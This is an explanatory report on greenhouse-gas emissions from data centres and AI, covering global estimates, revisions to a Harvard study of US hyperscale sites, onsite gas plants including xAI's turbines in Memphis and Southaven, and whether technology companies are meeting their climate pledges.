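Estimates of data centres' worldwide emissions in 2025 are fairly close. The IEA expects emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million in 2025. The United Nations University, a UN research body, put the 2025 figure at 189 million tonnes, about as much as Argentina emits, according to WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*. The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research organisation, estimated at least 170 million tonnes in *Climate Divide Data Centers*, produced for the campaign group Greenpeace.

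Dividing emissions by electricity use gives the carbon intensity behind each estimate. The table uses the IEA's 485 TWh for the Öko-Institut's figure.

| Estimate | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Implied carbon intensity (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Öko-Institut, 2025 | 485 | at least 170 | at least 350 |
| IEA, 2025 | 485 | about 175 | about 360 |
| UN University, 2025 | 448 | 189 | 422 |
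| UN University, 2030 | 935 | 399 | 427 |

All these intensities are below the 2024 world average of 473 g/kWh, which is plausible because US data centres use nearly half of all data-centre electricity and run on grids that average about 350 g/kWh. The UN University assumes less electricity use in 2025 than the IEA does but more carbon per kilowatt-hour, so its emissions total is slightly higher.

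The Öko-Institut uses location-based accounting and compares regions by carbon usage effectiveness, the emissions per kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses. This equals the grid's carbon intensity multiplied by the site's PUE. The European average is 263 grams, which would correspond to a grid at about 200 g/kWh if the average PUE were 1.3. The institute found much higher values in the United States and China.

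The projections differ more than the estimates for 2025, mainly because they make different assumptions about power plants. In the UN University's figures, carbon intensity is the same in 2030 as in 2025, so emissions double along with electricity use. The IEA also expects electricity use to double by 2030, but does not expect emissions to double until 2035. If data centres used 1,200 TWh in 2035, for example, the IEA's projection of 350 million tonnes for that year would imply about 290 g/kWh. At the UN University's carbon intensity, the same electricity would cause about 510 million tonnes, close to the Öko-Institut's highest projection of 529 million.

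The IEA's lower figure therefore depends on grids becoming cleaner while data centres grow quickly. Many developers are now building gas plants to power their sites, which would make cleaner grids harder to achieve. Even on the IEA's projection, data centres would produce about 2% of global power sector emissions in 2035.

### The Harvard estimate for the United States

The most detailed US estimate starts with individual buildings. Guidi and colleagues, a Harvard-led team, bought a list of 675 hyperscale sites from Baxtel, a company that tracks data centres. They checked it against building maps and satellite images and kept the 403 sites whose floor area they could establish. Baxtel had electrical capacity figures for 397 of these, and the team estimated the other six with a statistical model. Those six add only about 1% to the total.

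The sites have an average capacity of 39.9 MW and a combined capacity of about 16 GW. Engineers size a data centre's electrical systems for the hottest days and add a margin for safety and future growth, so the average draw is well below the maximum. The researchers' central assumption was that average draw is 58% of capacity, based partly on another team's engineering model. When they checked this using typical power usage effectiveness (PUE) values for each region's climate, they got 59%.

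At 58%, the 403 sites used 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, or 1.8% of US electricity. The IEA's figures imply that all US hyperscale sites used about 120 TWh in 2024, so the sample accounts for roughly two-thirds of their electricity use. The 142 sites in Virginia used 21 TWh. Sites in Oregon used 11 TWh, those in Ohio 9 TWh and those in Iowa 7 TWh.

The researchers then assigned each data centre to its balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply and demand on a regional grid. They used a form of location-based accounting, assuming that each power plant in the region supplies a share of the data centre's electricity equal to its share of the region's annual generation.

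### Why the Harvard figure fell

The team released three versions of its results in 2026. A February manuscript (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*) gave more than 52 million tonnes. A June preprint gave about 45 million. The final paper, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November, gave 25.7 million, according to an accompanying article by the senior author (Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*).

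| Version | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February manuscript | about 93 | over 52 | about 560 | 52% above |
| June preprint | 82 | 45 (37–54) | 545 | 48% above |
| November paper | 82 | 25.7 (21–31) | 314 | 10% below |

The drop between February and June appears to come mostly from a change in the assumed load. For comparison with earlier work, the June preprint includes an alternative case at 66% of capacity, which gives 93.5 TWh. Newer data on power plants lowered the estimated carbon intensity by about 3%.

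The emissions estimate fell from about 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in June to 25.7 million in November because the carbon intensity used fell from 545 to 314 g/kWh. The electricity estimate stayed at 82 TWh. *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the November intensity.

The June preprint's national figures have the same mismatch between fuel mix and carbon intensity as its PJM figures. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, with 38% from gas and 15% from coal. Fossil-fuel plants would have had to emit about 1,010 g/kWh for the average over all electricity to reach 545 g/kWh. At the rates of PJM's median coal and gas units, the mix would produce only about 280 g/kWh. Older and less efficient gas plants would raise this somewhat, bringing it close to the final paper's 314 g/kWh.

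Federal data point the same way. All three versions rely on eGRID, an EPA database of US power plants. When every plant supplies a share equal to its share of generation, the carbon intensity of a region reduces to a simple ratio:

**carbon intensity = total emissions of all plants ÷ total generation of all plants**

Nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants should lower a region's average emissions per kWh, because their output counts towards generation while the EPA's *Technical Guide for eGRID2023* (2025) sets their CO2 at zero. The June preprint gave a figure of 535 g/kWh for the PJM region. In the EPA's *Summary Data* (2025), the three areas that cover most of PJM's territory average about 269, 271 and 413 g/kWh, so PJM as a whole cannot reach 535.

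The researchers most likely applied an emission rate for fuel-burning plants to all electricity. One passage in the June preprint labels the PJM figure "combustion CI" (combustion carbon intensity). A combustion rate divides emissions by the output of fuel-burning plants only, leaving out nuclear, hydro, wind and solar. Fossil fuels supplied 60% of PJM's electricity, and 60% of 535 g/kWh is 321 g/kWh, which fits the EPA's figures. The same correction for the whole sample gives about 294 g/kWh. Biomass plants and regional differences could account for the remaining gap to 314 g/kWh. This explanation is an inference from the numbers and does not come from the researchers.

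The error would also explain why data centres seemed to run on unusually dirty power. The June preprint compared its figure of 545 g/kWh for data centres with a national average of about 370 g/kWh for all power plants. Fossil fuels supplied about 60% of US electricity in 2023, so a national rate for fuel-burning plants alone would have been around 570 to 580 g/kWh, slightly above the data centres' figure. The November paper compares 314 g/kWh for data centres with 348 g/kWh nationally, and both figures include all plants. The estimated share of data-centre demand on grids dirtier than the national average fell from 90% in the June preprint to about a quarter in the November paper.

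### How far to trust the published figure

The November estimate is much more credible than the earlier ones because it agrees with the fuel mix and the EPA's data. Several outside experts told the Associated Press that its conclusions were realistic and that modelling was reasonable given how little the companies disclose (Borenstein and McDermott (2026), in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*). The total is about the same as Denmark's annual CO2 emissions and nearly two and a half times the 10.5 million tonnes that an earlier study estimated for US hyperscale sites in 2018.

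The figure excludes smaller data centres and the hyperscale sites missing from the sample. If all US data centres used about 200 TWh in 2024, as the IEA estimates, their emissions at 314 to 348 g/kWh would be 63 to 70 million tonnes. The eGRID data exclude electricity lost in transmission and emissions from extracting and transporting fuel, such as methane leaks from gas wells. They may also miss some gas plants built at data centres to supply them directly. Because the method uses average rather than marginal emissions, it does not measure how much new data centres would add to emissions.

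Dominici notes that the industry has continued to grow since the study period ended in April 2025, so emissions in 2026 could already be much higher. A kilowatt-hour used in Wyoming caused more than twice the emissions of one used in Oregon, where hydropower is plentiful.

### Emissions from AI alone

The best-known estimate for AI alone comes from Fengqi You's group at Cornell University. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) projected how many AI servers companies would install in the United States between 2024 and 2030, based on supply-chain bottlenecks. It estimated that these servers would add 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. At the current US average emissions of 348 g/kWh, that is roughly 70 to 125 TWh of electricity a year.

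News coverage sometimes misreported the result. The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* examines a widely shared headline claiming that planned US data centres would emit as much as 24 million cars. The study's 24 million figure is in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and a typical American car emits four to five tonnes a year. Marshall's (2025) E&E News article, *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*, gave the correct comparison of 5 to 10 million cars.

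Cornell's range for AI servers starts near Harvard's total for all computing at 403 of the country's largest sites. The figures can be this close because Harvard's covers only the year that ended in April 2025, while Cornell's range comes from projections that run to 2030 and include AI servers outside the Harvard sample. The Cornell figures are therefore not a measurement of what AI emitted in 2025.

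To reduce the industry's emissions, the Cornell team recommended building data centres in states with plentiful renewable energy and less pressure on water supplies, including Texas, Nebraska, Montana and South Dakota, according to the University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute. Even with the best practices, offsetting the remaining emissions could take 28 GW of wind power or 43 GW of solar.

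The advice on location works only if new data centres are built together with new wind and solar plants. In the region that includes most of Nebraska and South Dakota, emissions currently average about 417 g/kWh in the EPA's data, 20% above the US average. A data centre that connected to the existing grid there without new wind or solar plants would have higher emissions than one in an average location.

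The electricity used by accelerated servers gives a rough estimate of AI's use worldwide. In 2024 they used about 83 TWh, or 20% of data-centre electricity. If their use grew by 50% in 2025, as electricity use did at AI-focused sites, it would have reached about 125 TWh, a quarter of all data-centre electricity. At 360 g of CO2 per kWh, that would have caused about 45 million tonnes of CO2, or roughly 0.1% of the world's energy-related emissions.

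This estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more, because it uses accelerated servers as a stand-in for AI and takes its growth rate from a different set of machines. If the United States accounts for about half of the total, as it does for data centres in general, its share would be about 22 million tonnes. This is just below Cornell's range, as one would expect for a year near the start of Cornell's projection.

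### Emissions from making the hardware

The UN University's report focuses on energy use, and the Harvard study counts only emissions from power plants. Neither total includes embodied emissions, which come from making the equipment and constructing the buildings. No reliable worldwide figure exists for embodied emissions, partly because chip manufacturers publish little about individual products.

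In the life-cycle assessment of Google's AI chips, about 10% of emissions came from sources other than operation, before any credit for clean-power contracts. Google's figures for a Gemini prompt imply a similar share. As a rough guide, if the same share applied to every data centre, these embodied emissions would add about 20 million tonnes a year to the worldwide total, including about 5 million for AI. Google designs its own chips and uses them intensively, so the share could be higher for companies whose servers are idle more often.

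These assessments spread the emissions from making a server over its working life, which understates what factories emit while the industry is expanding. Suppose servers last five years and manufacturers make 50% more of them each year. Making this year's servers would then emit nearly twice as much as a life-cycle assessment assigns to the year. Those emissions occur before the servers are used, so switching data centres to cleaner electricity later would not reduce them.

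## Why are new AI data centres turning to gas, and how much could that emit?

Developers are building gas-fired power plants at new AI data centres mainly because a grid connection can take years and they expect a gas plant to start sooner. These onsite, or behind-the-meter, plants supply the data centres directly. If developers built every such plant they had announced in the United States by August 2026, the plants would emit about 320 million tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly a fifth of what the US power sector emits now. The IEA expects far fewer plants by 2030, which would emit perhaps 40 to 70 million tonnes a year.

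### The wait for a grid connection

Before connecting a large new customer, a grid operator studies whether the extra load could destabilise the network. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that developers in Texas requested tens of gigawatts of data-centre connections every month in 2025 but won approval for barely more than one gigawatt in a year.

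Many of the requests are speculative, because a developer may apply to several utilities for the same project. By mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had received requests for 35 GW, and 68% of them came from applicants who controlled no land for the site. These requests lengthen the queue, which encourages developers to file more. New power plants also wait up to five years to connect, so utilities can't quickly add supply.

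Delays in opening a data centre are expensive. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud business earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, opening a 400 MW site six months early brings in $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion of extra revenue, which can justify paying much more for electricity.

Technology companies also face political pressure. In March 2026 President Trump asked them to make a voluntary pledge to build their own power plants or otherwise cover their energy costs, so that households would not pay those costs.

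### Constant demand and sudden swings

Data centres run day and night, and their owners want very few interruptions. They also want so much power so quickly that wind and solar construction cannot keep up, according to ABC News' *As gas plants rise to power AI, renewable energy allies are fighting* (2026). Solar panels need batteries or other backup after dark, and most new reactor designs are years from operation. A gas plant can run at any hour, and Texas, Pennsylvania and other gas-producing states already have the pipelines.

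Demand is constant over a day but can change sharply within a second. Thousands of chips training one model start and finish each step together, so their total power use rises and falls with each step. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* describes a case from the IEA's research in which a block of training computers increased its power use from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

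Such swings can disturb the grid, and some grid operators now limit how fast a large customer may change its load. Onsite gas turbines cannot respond fast enough either, so data centres need batteries or capacitors to absorb the swings whether they use grid power or their own gas.

### Scarce turbines

Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Data centres were "not the direct cause", according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's report, but their developers now compete for the same turbines. The article puts the wait for a turbine at five years, and *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports backlogs stretching to 2032.

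The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, but they take the longest to obtain and build. Developers in a hurry choose smaller simple-cycle turbines, which waste that heat, or gas engines similar to those in ships. The delivery times in the table come from Pandey and colleagues and the IEA. The emission rates come from *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, a US campaign group.

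| Equipment | Wait for delivery | Time to install | Emissions (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | about 5 years | about 2 years | 390 |
| Gas engines | 15–24 months | up to 10 months | 445 |
| Small simple-cycle turbines | 12–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 600 |

A simple-cycle turbine emits about 50% more per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant, and about 70% more than the US grid average of 348 g/kWh. Developers can shorten the wait by renting turbines or buying used ones.

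### Why onsite plants need spare capacity

A data centre on the grid can draw on hundreds of power plants, so the failure of one hardly matters. A site that relies on its own plant must have enough spare generators to cover repairs, breakdowns and sudden peaks in demand. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30% to 70% more onsite capacity than the data centre needs.

Suppose a site needs 100 MW and uses 16 MW turbines. Seven turbines would supply 112 MW. If the operator wants to keep running with one turbine under repair and another broken down, it needs nine, with a total capacity of 144 MW, or 44% more than the site's demand.

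The spare machines raise the cost, but they also mean the plant can't run at full output all year. With 30% to 70% extra capacity, average output would be only 59% to 77% of the maximum even if the data centre always drew its full load. Emissions fall somewhat less than output, because turbines burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour when they run well below capacity.

### Emissions on paper

A developer needs a construction permit under the Clean Air Act, the main US air-pollution law, before building a gas plant. The application includes the plant's "potential to emit", which is how much it would emit in a year if it ran as much as the permit allows, with the required pollution controls. Actual emissions are usually lower, although some plants exceed their limits.

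Some developers limit their plants' potential to emit. Fundamental Data, which plans a 1.6 GW plant in West Virginia, said it would restrict operating hours so that the plant would count as a "minor" source of pollution and face less strict rules.

In April 2026, WIRED added up the emissions listed in permit documents for gas projects at 11 data-centre campuses linked to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The projects could emit more than 129 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than Morocco emitted in 2024 (Taft (2026), in *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations*). US permits generally use short tons, which are about 9% lighter than metric tonnes. If WIRED did not convert them, its total equals about 117 million metric tonnes.

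Bird and colleagues counted far more projects, using public records up to the end of April 2026. They found 74 planned plants with a combined capacity of 143 GW and potential emissions of 662 million short tons (600 million tonnes) a year. They used the emissions figure from a plant's permit document if there was one. Otherwise they multiplied the plant's capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and an emission rate, generally assuming simple-cycle turbines unless the developer had announced something else.

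The project with the highest potential emissions is a 9.2 GW plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Running at full output all year, it would emit about 53 million short tons, more than New York City emits from all its energy use, transport and waste. Its developer, like those of many other projects, had not applied for an air permit by the end of April.

| Permit status, April 2026 | Projects | Potential emissions (million tonnes a year) |
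|---|---|---|
| No application | 43 | 350 |
| Application pending | 15 | 103 |
| Draft permit | 4 | 26 |
| Final permit | 24 | 121 |

The projects add up to more than 74 because some plants need several permits. About 58% of the potential emissions would come from projects that have not filed an application, and only four projects were under construction.

Others have since repeated the 662 million figure without these qualifications. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, calls it 45% of the US power industry's emissions, but that percentage comes from dividing short tons by metric tonnes. The correct share is 40%, and emissions would reach that level only if developers built every plant and ran it at its maximum all year.

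### Bloomberg and the Financial Times

*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) analyses 99 proposed plants tracked by the research firm BloombergNEF, with a combined capacity of 126 GW. At 60% of full output, an industry average, they would emit 318 million tonnes a year, compared with 1,485 million tonnes from the whole US power sector in 2025. At full output they would emit about 530 million tonnes.

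Bloomberg's estimate is about half the Environmental Integrity Project's, but both imply almost the same emissions per kilowatt-hour, about 480 grams. Scaling the campaign group's 600 million tonnes to Bloomberg's smaller capacity gives 529 million. Assuming the plants run at 60% of full output reduces that to 317 million, close to Bloomberg's 318 million.

The 60% assumption is more realistic because onsite plants need spare machines. A plant with 50% extra capacity, serving a data centre that averages 80% of its full load, would run at 53% of capacity.

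In August 2026 the Financial Times estimated that the 60 largest data centres that leading US technology companies are building would emit 101.5 million tons of CO2 a year. Jalopnik's *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction* reports the result but not the method. The newspaper's estimate covers data centres rather than gas plants, and fewer developers than Bloomberg's, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

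The Financial Times estimate equals the emissions of 24 million cars at 4.2 tons each. It is a more likely source of a widely shared headline about 24 million cars than a misreading of the Cornell study, which was The Next Web's explanation.

### The Sierra Club's estimate

The highest estimate comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution*, which the Sierra Club, a US environmental group, published in November 2026. The estimate is the sum of three amounts, all in short tons.

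- Data centres served by utilities would add 170 million tons a year by 2030. This assumes that 40% of the power from more than 550 planned utility gas plants goes to data centres, and allows for new zero-emission plants.
- The 12 onsite projects with the highest emissions would add nearly 180 million tons.
- All other onsite projects would add 331 million tons.

The total is 681 million short tons, or 618 million tonnes, which would raise US power-sector emissions by about 42% from their 2025 level. Three-quarters of it comes from onsite plants, for which the group used an updated version of the Environmental Integrity Project's database. The estimate therefore does not independently confirm the similar figure of 662 million.

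The Sierra Club overstates the status of at least one of the 12 largest projects by describing them as "permitted" to emit their totals. The developer of the Monarch project in West Virginia has proposed 8 GW but applied for an air permit for only 2.1 GW.

Other forecasters expect much less. *New US Data Centers Projected to Emit More Carbon* (Roston and Raimonde, 2026) compares several of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists projected that data centres could raise power-sector emissions by 19% to 29%, or up to 342 million tons a year by 2035. The research firm Rhodium Group expects the sector's emissions to fall as renewables spread, and even its highest scenario puts 2040 emissions 24% below the 2025 level. Brendan Pierpont of the think tank Energy Innovation told Bloomberg that a large reversal was a risk but "not a foregone conclusion".

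| Estimate | What it counts | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Taft, for WIRED | Gas projects at 11 campuses, at permit maximum | 117–129 |
| Bird and colleagues | 74 onsite plants, at maximum output | 600 |
| Day and Chediak | 99 onsite plants, at 60% of maximum | 318 |
| Financial Times, via Jalopnik | 60 large data centres | about 100 |
| Sierra Club | Onsite plants at maximum, plus data centres' share of new utility gas | 618 |

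### How many plants will developers build?

The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is 12% to 21% of the capacity in Bloomberg's list. If these plants ran at the same rate and emitted the same amount per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 38 to 68 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Even the lower figure is well above the Harvard team's 25.7 million tonnes for 403 large US data centres.

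The agency's satellite tracking helps explain why it expects so little, since developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects it followed. Kauf's (2026) presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI*, puts the US pipeline at 47 GW. *The IEA Weighs in* gives 70 GW of proposed onsite capacity, with only 5.6 GW of it under construction.

Some large projects are in trouble. Project Matador, near Amarillo in Texas, accounts for 40 million of the 662 million short tons. Its developer, Fermi America, has a permit for 6 GW of gas turbines and has begun construction, but had not announced a main customer by the time Bird and colleagues wrote. Its share price had fallen 81% since October 2025, and its chief executive and finance chief resigned in April. In September 2026 Oracle warned that Project Jupiter, a New Mexico data centre whose two gas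 plants account for another 14 million short tons, might miss its 2028 opening date.

The IEA's range could prove too low, because it dates from April 2026 and developers have proposed many more gas plants since. According to Nelder, Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, had counted 189 GW of planned US gas capacity tied to data centres by August, nearly double its count six months earlier. But most of this capacity is unlikely to run by 2030 because of the wait for turbines.

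All these totals also count the plants' full emissions and don't subtract what the same data centres would have caused by using the grid. Extra demand on PJM's grid at first causes emissions of roughly 500 to 550 grams per kilowatt-hour, about as much as a typical onsite gas plant. Choosing onsite gas may therefore add little to emissions in the short run if developers would have built the data centre anyway. It adds more if it lets developers open more data centres sooner, or if the plants keep running as the grid gets cleaner.

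### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how quickly a developer could open a large data centre with its own gas power. In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build Colossus, a data centre for training its Grok models, in the south of the city. xAI says it launched the site in 122 days. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, approved 150 MW of grid power and later another 150 MW, but xAI wanted more than local suppliers could provide.

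To fill the gap, it rented truck-mounted turbines, which crews can install in weeks, and brought in mobile gas engines. The Southern Environmental Law Center helped organise flights over the site and counted 35 turbines. Thermal images showed at least 33 of them running. The site is in Boxtown, a neighbourhood founded by formerly enslaved people after the Civil War, where residents already lived near an oil refinery and a steel mill.

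The law center formally notified xAI that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI then removed all but 15 of the turbines, and the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for those.

For its Colossus 2 data centre, xAI installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Pandey and colleagues say that building at a state border can improve the chances of an early permit, and that Mississippi moved faster than Tennessee. On 13 February 2026, the law center and Earthjustice, another legal group, sent a second notice on behalf of the NAACP, alleging that xAI had installed 27 turbines in Southaven without a permit. An Earthjustice lawyer said some families lived half a mile away.

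xAI had by then applied for a permit for 41 turbines. Hundreds of residents testified about noise and air pollution at a hearing on 17 February, and Mississippi's environmental regulator granted the permit on 11 March. Bird and colleagues list the Southaven plant at 1,240 MW, with potential emissions of 6.4 million short tons of greenhouse gases a year, or 5.8 million tonnes.

Despite the permits, the Southern Environmental Law Center and others are now suing xAI, according to NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*.

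### Coal plants that stay open

Data centres can also raise emissions by keeping old power plants in use. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, utilities, plant owners and the federal government are moving to run ageing coal plants past their planned retirement dates as demand from AI grows. In a November 2026 press release, the Sierra Club accused the Tennessee Valley Authority's board of delaying coal retirements indefinitely to serve data centres.

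TVA supplies xAI, but the accusation comes from a group that campaigns to close coal plants, and the group doesn't identify which closures data centres delayed. Utilities may keep a plant open for several reasons at once, including growing demand from other customers and federal support for coal.

A 1 GW coal plant running at half its capacity produces 4.4 TWh a year and, at 900 g/kWh, emits about 3.9 million tonnes. An efficient gas plant would emit about 1.7 million tonnes for the same electricity, so each year's delay in replacing the coal plant with gas would add about 2.2 million tonnes. The counts of onsite gas plants do not include these emissions.

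### The companies' replies

Two of the largest gas projects in Texas are for Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon is developing an 8,000-acre site in Pecos County, and Chevron is building a gas plant for Microsoft about 30 miles away. According to regulatory filings, the plants could together emit up to 45 million tonnes a year. Spokespeople for Amazon and Microsoft told Bloomberg that their companies' climate goals had not changed, and Amazon is considering solar power and batteries for its site.

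Technology companies are also among the biggest buyers of clean power. They signed around 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025, according to the IEA. They also have contracts with existing nuclear plants and are supporting advanced geothermal power. Google is investing billions of dollars in solar, wind, geothermal, nuclear and batteries. One data-centre operator signed an agreement for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous largest. The IEA expects battery storage at data centres to grow from about 5 GW to 20–25 GW by 2030.

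Their agreements with developers of small modular reactors (compact nuclear plants) grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by April 2026. But these agreements are conditional, and Pandey and colleagues expect nuclear, geothermal and most other alternatives to add little new supply over the next three years or so. Batteries help with load swings but must charge from another source. A company also cannot use clean-power certificates to cancel the Scope 1 emissions from its own gas plant.

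### Is gas only a bridge?

The industry's main defence of onsite gas is that it is temporary. A data centre runs on its own plant until it is connected to the grid, then keeps the plant as backup. Pandey and colleagues describe this as xAI's strategy and say other developers are copying it.

Switching from onsite gas to grid power makes economic sense for some sites because onsite power often costs more. Small turbines and engines can then serve as backup, since they can start within minutes, and a rental company can take back its turbines. The IEA also finds that most data centres prefer a grid connection.

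Gas plants commonly last 30 years or more. A 1 GW plant running at 60% of capacity and emitting 480 g/kWh would emit 2.5 million tonnes a year, or about 13 million over five years as a temporary power source and 76 million over 30 years. If it became a backup plant after five years and ran for 100 hours a year, it would add only about 1.2 million tonnes over the remaining 25 years.

The data centre would still need electricity during those 25 years. At today's US average of 348 g/kWh, moving to the grid would cut its yearly emissions by only about a quarter, from 2.5 to 1.8 million tonnes. Emissions would therefore become low only if the grid gets much cleaner, which is harder if utilities build gas plants and delay coal closures to serve data centres.

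The argument is also less convincing for the largest projects. A combined-cycle plant that takes years to obtain and build may be ready no sooner than a grid connection, and the IEA doubts that onsite gas is necessarily faster for data centres at scale. Few grids could take over the 9.2 GW load planned at Portsmouth within a few years. Some developers intend to sell surplus power to the grid later, which would give them a reason to keep their plants running.

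xAI's record in Memphis is mixed. It removed 20 turbines, but only after the threat of a lawsuit, and it obtained a permit to keep the other 15 even with TVA's approval for 300 MW of grid power. A permit that limited a plant's running hours once the grid connection opened would make the promise enforceable.

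## Are the technology companies keeping their climate promises?

The technology companies are mostly not keeping their climate promises. Google and Meta promised net-zero emissions by 2030, meaning they would cancel out whatever they still emitted, and Microsoft promised to remove more than it emitted. Instead, their reported emissions are 58% to 107% above their starting levels. Amazon set a later deadline of 2040, and its emissions are also 58% above their starting level. All four have kept a narrower promise to buy as much clean electricity each year as they use, but those purchases do not cover the largest part of their reported emissions, which comes from suppliers, construction and hardware.

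### Pledges and reported emissions

The table gives totals for Scopes 1, 2 and 3 in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The latest figures are for 2025, except Microsoft's, which cover the year to June 2025.

| Company | Pledge | Base year | Market-based total, base year → latest | Location-based total | Change to the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030, halving emissions | 2019 | about 10 → 18.8 (+82%) | 31.2 in 2025 | Kept, but now called a "moonshot" |
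| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | 2020 | about 13 → 20.3 (+58%) | Up 15% in the latest year | Kept |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 2019 | about 51 → 80.8 (+58%) | about 99 in 2025 | Kept, with a new intensity goal for electricity |
| Meta | Net zero by 2030 | 2021 | 5.7 → 11.9 (+107%) | 10.2 → 21.7 (+114%) | Under review |

Google's 2025 figures come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on its parent company, Alphabet. Meta's base-year figures come from its *Environmental Data Index* (2025), and its latest totals from Clancy's *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (2026). Meta's net-zero pledge names no base year, so the table uses 2021, the base year of its supporting targets. Microsoft's total comes from Cruz's *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (2026), a consultancy's review of the companies' data. Amazon's comes from McDonnell's *Amazon's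 rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (2026). The baselines for Google, Microsoft and Amazon are calculated from their latest totals and percentage increases.

Amazon's total is the largest partly because it includes warehouses, deliveries and the goods it buys, so much of it has nothing to do with AI.

Google also publishes a lower total, 14.5 million tonnes, which it uses to track its pledge. This "ambition-based" figure leaves out about 4.4 million tonnes, mostly supply-chain emissions. It has risen 81% since 2019, so Google would have to cut it to about 4 million tonnes by 2030 to halve the 2019 level. These emissions rose by 18% in 2025 and would now have to fall by about 23% a year for five years.

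Three of the companies still stand by their pledges but now describe them differently. Cruz counted the phrase "net-zero goal" five times in Google's 2024 environmental report and not once in the next two, while mentions of "moonshot" rose from about four to about twenty. Google had already stopped claiming carbon-neutral operations in 2023. Its chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, replies in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026) that the targets were "intentionally aspirational" from the start. Microsoft compared its emissions with 2020 levels in its 2024 and 2025 reports, but the text of its 2026 report gives only the increase over the previous year, so readers have to work out the change since 2020 from a separate data sheet.

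### Construction, hardware and electricity

Under market-based accounting, Scope 3 makes up 85% of Google's emissions. More than half of that, 9.0 million tonnes, comes mainly from capital goods, such as servers, networking equipment and the steel and concrete in new buildings. Google's supply-chain emissions rose 25% in 2025, while its operational emissions fell 2%. Brandt attributes the rise to the scale of new AI infrastructure and Asian suppliers on grids with little clean power.

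Meta's emissions grew mainly for the same reason. Its emissions from capital goods rose by 58% in 2025, or about 3.2 million tonnes, out of a total increase of 3.7 million.

Companies count the emissions from making a server or constructing a building in the year they buy it, rather than spreading them over its working life. A construction boom therefore raises their totals immediately, and a slowdown would lower them just as quickly. The figures are also uncertain. Google used data from suppliers for only about 7% of its capital-goods emissions and estimated the rest from life-cycle models, industry averages and spending.

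Electricity accounts for a much larger share of emissions under location-based accounting. Google's electricity caused 15.1 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 by that method, almost as much as its 15.9 million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions. Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* reports that Google's location-based total grew by 29% that year. More than half of that growth came from electricity.

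The gap between the two methods is even wider at Meta. Meta used 18.4 TWh of electricity in 2024, which caused 5.97 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method. Its market-based figure was 1,358 tonnes, about what 300 American cars emit in a year.

Google matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy in 2025 but still reported 2.8 million tonnes of market-based Scope 2 emissions. Its regional figures help explain why:

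| Region | Location-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) | Market-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.7 | 0.8 | 93% |
| Asia-Pacific | 2.2 | 1.9 | 16% |

The 100% figure is a worldwide yearly total, so extra purchases in one region can make up for a shortage in another, but they do not cancel the emissions reported in the region with the shortage. Google also has a stricter goal of using carbon-free power every hour on each local grid by 2030. It reached 65% in 2025, down from 66%, and only 13% in Asia-Pacific, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

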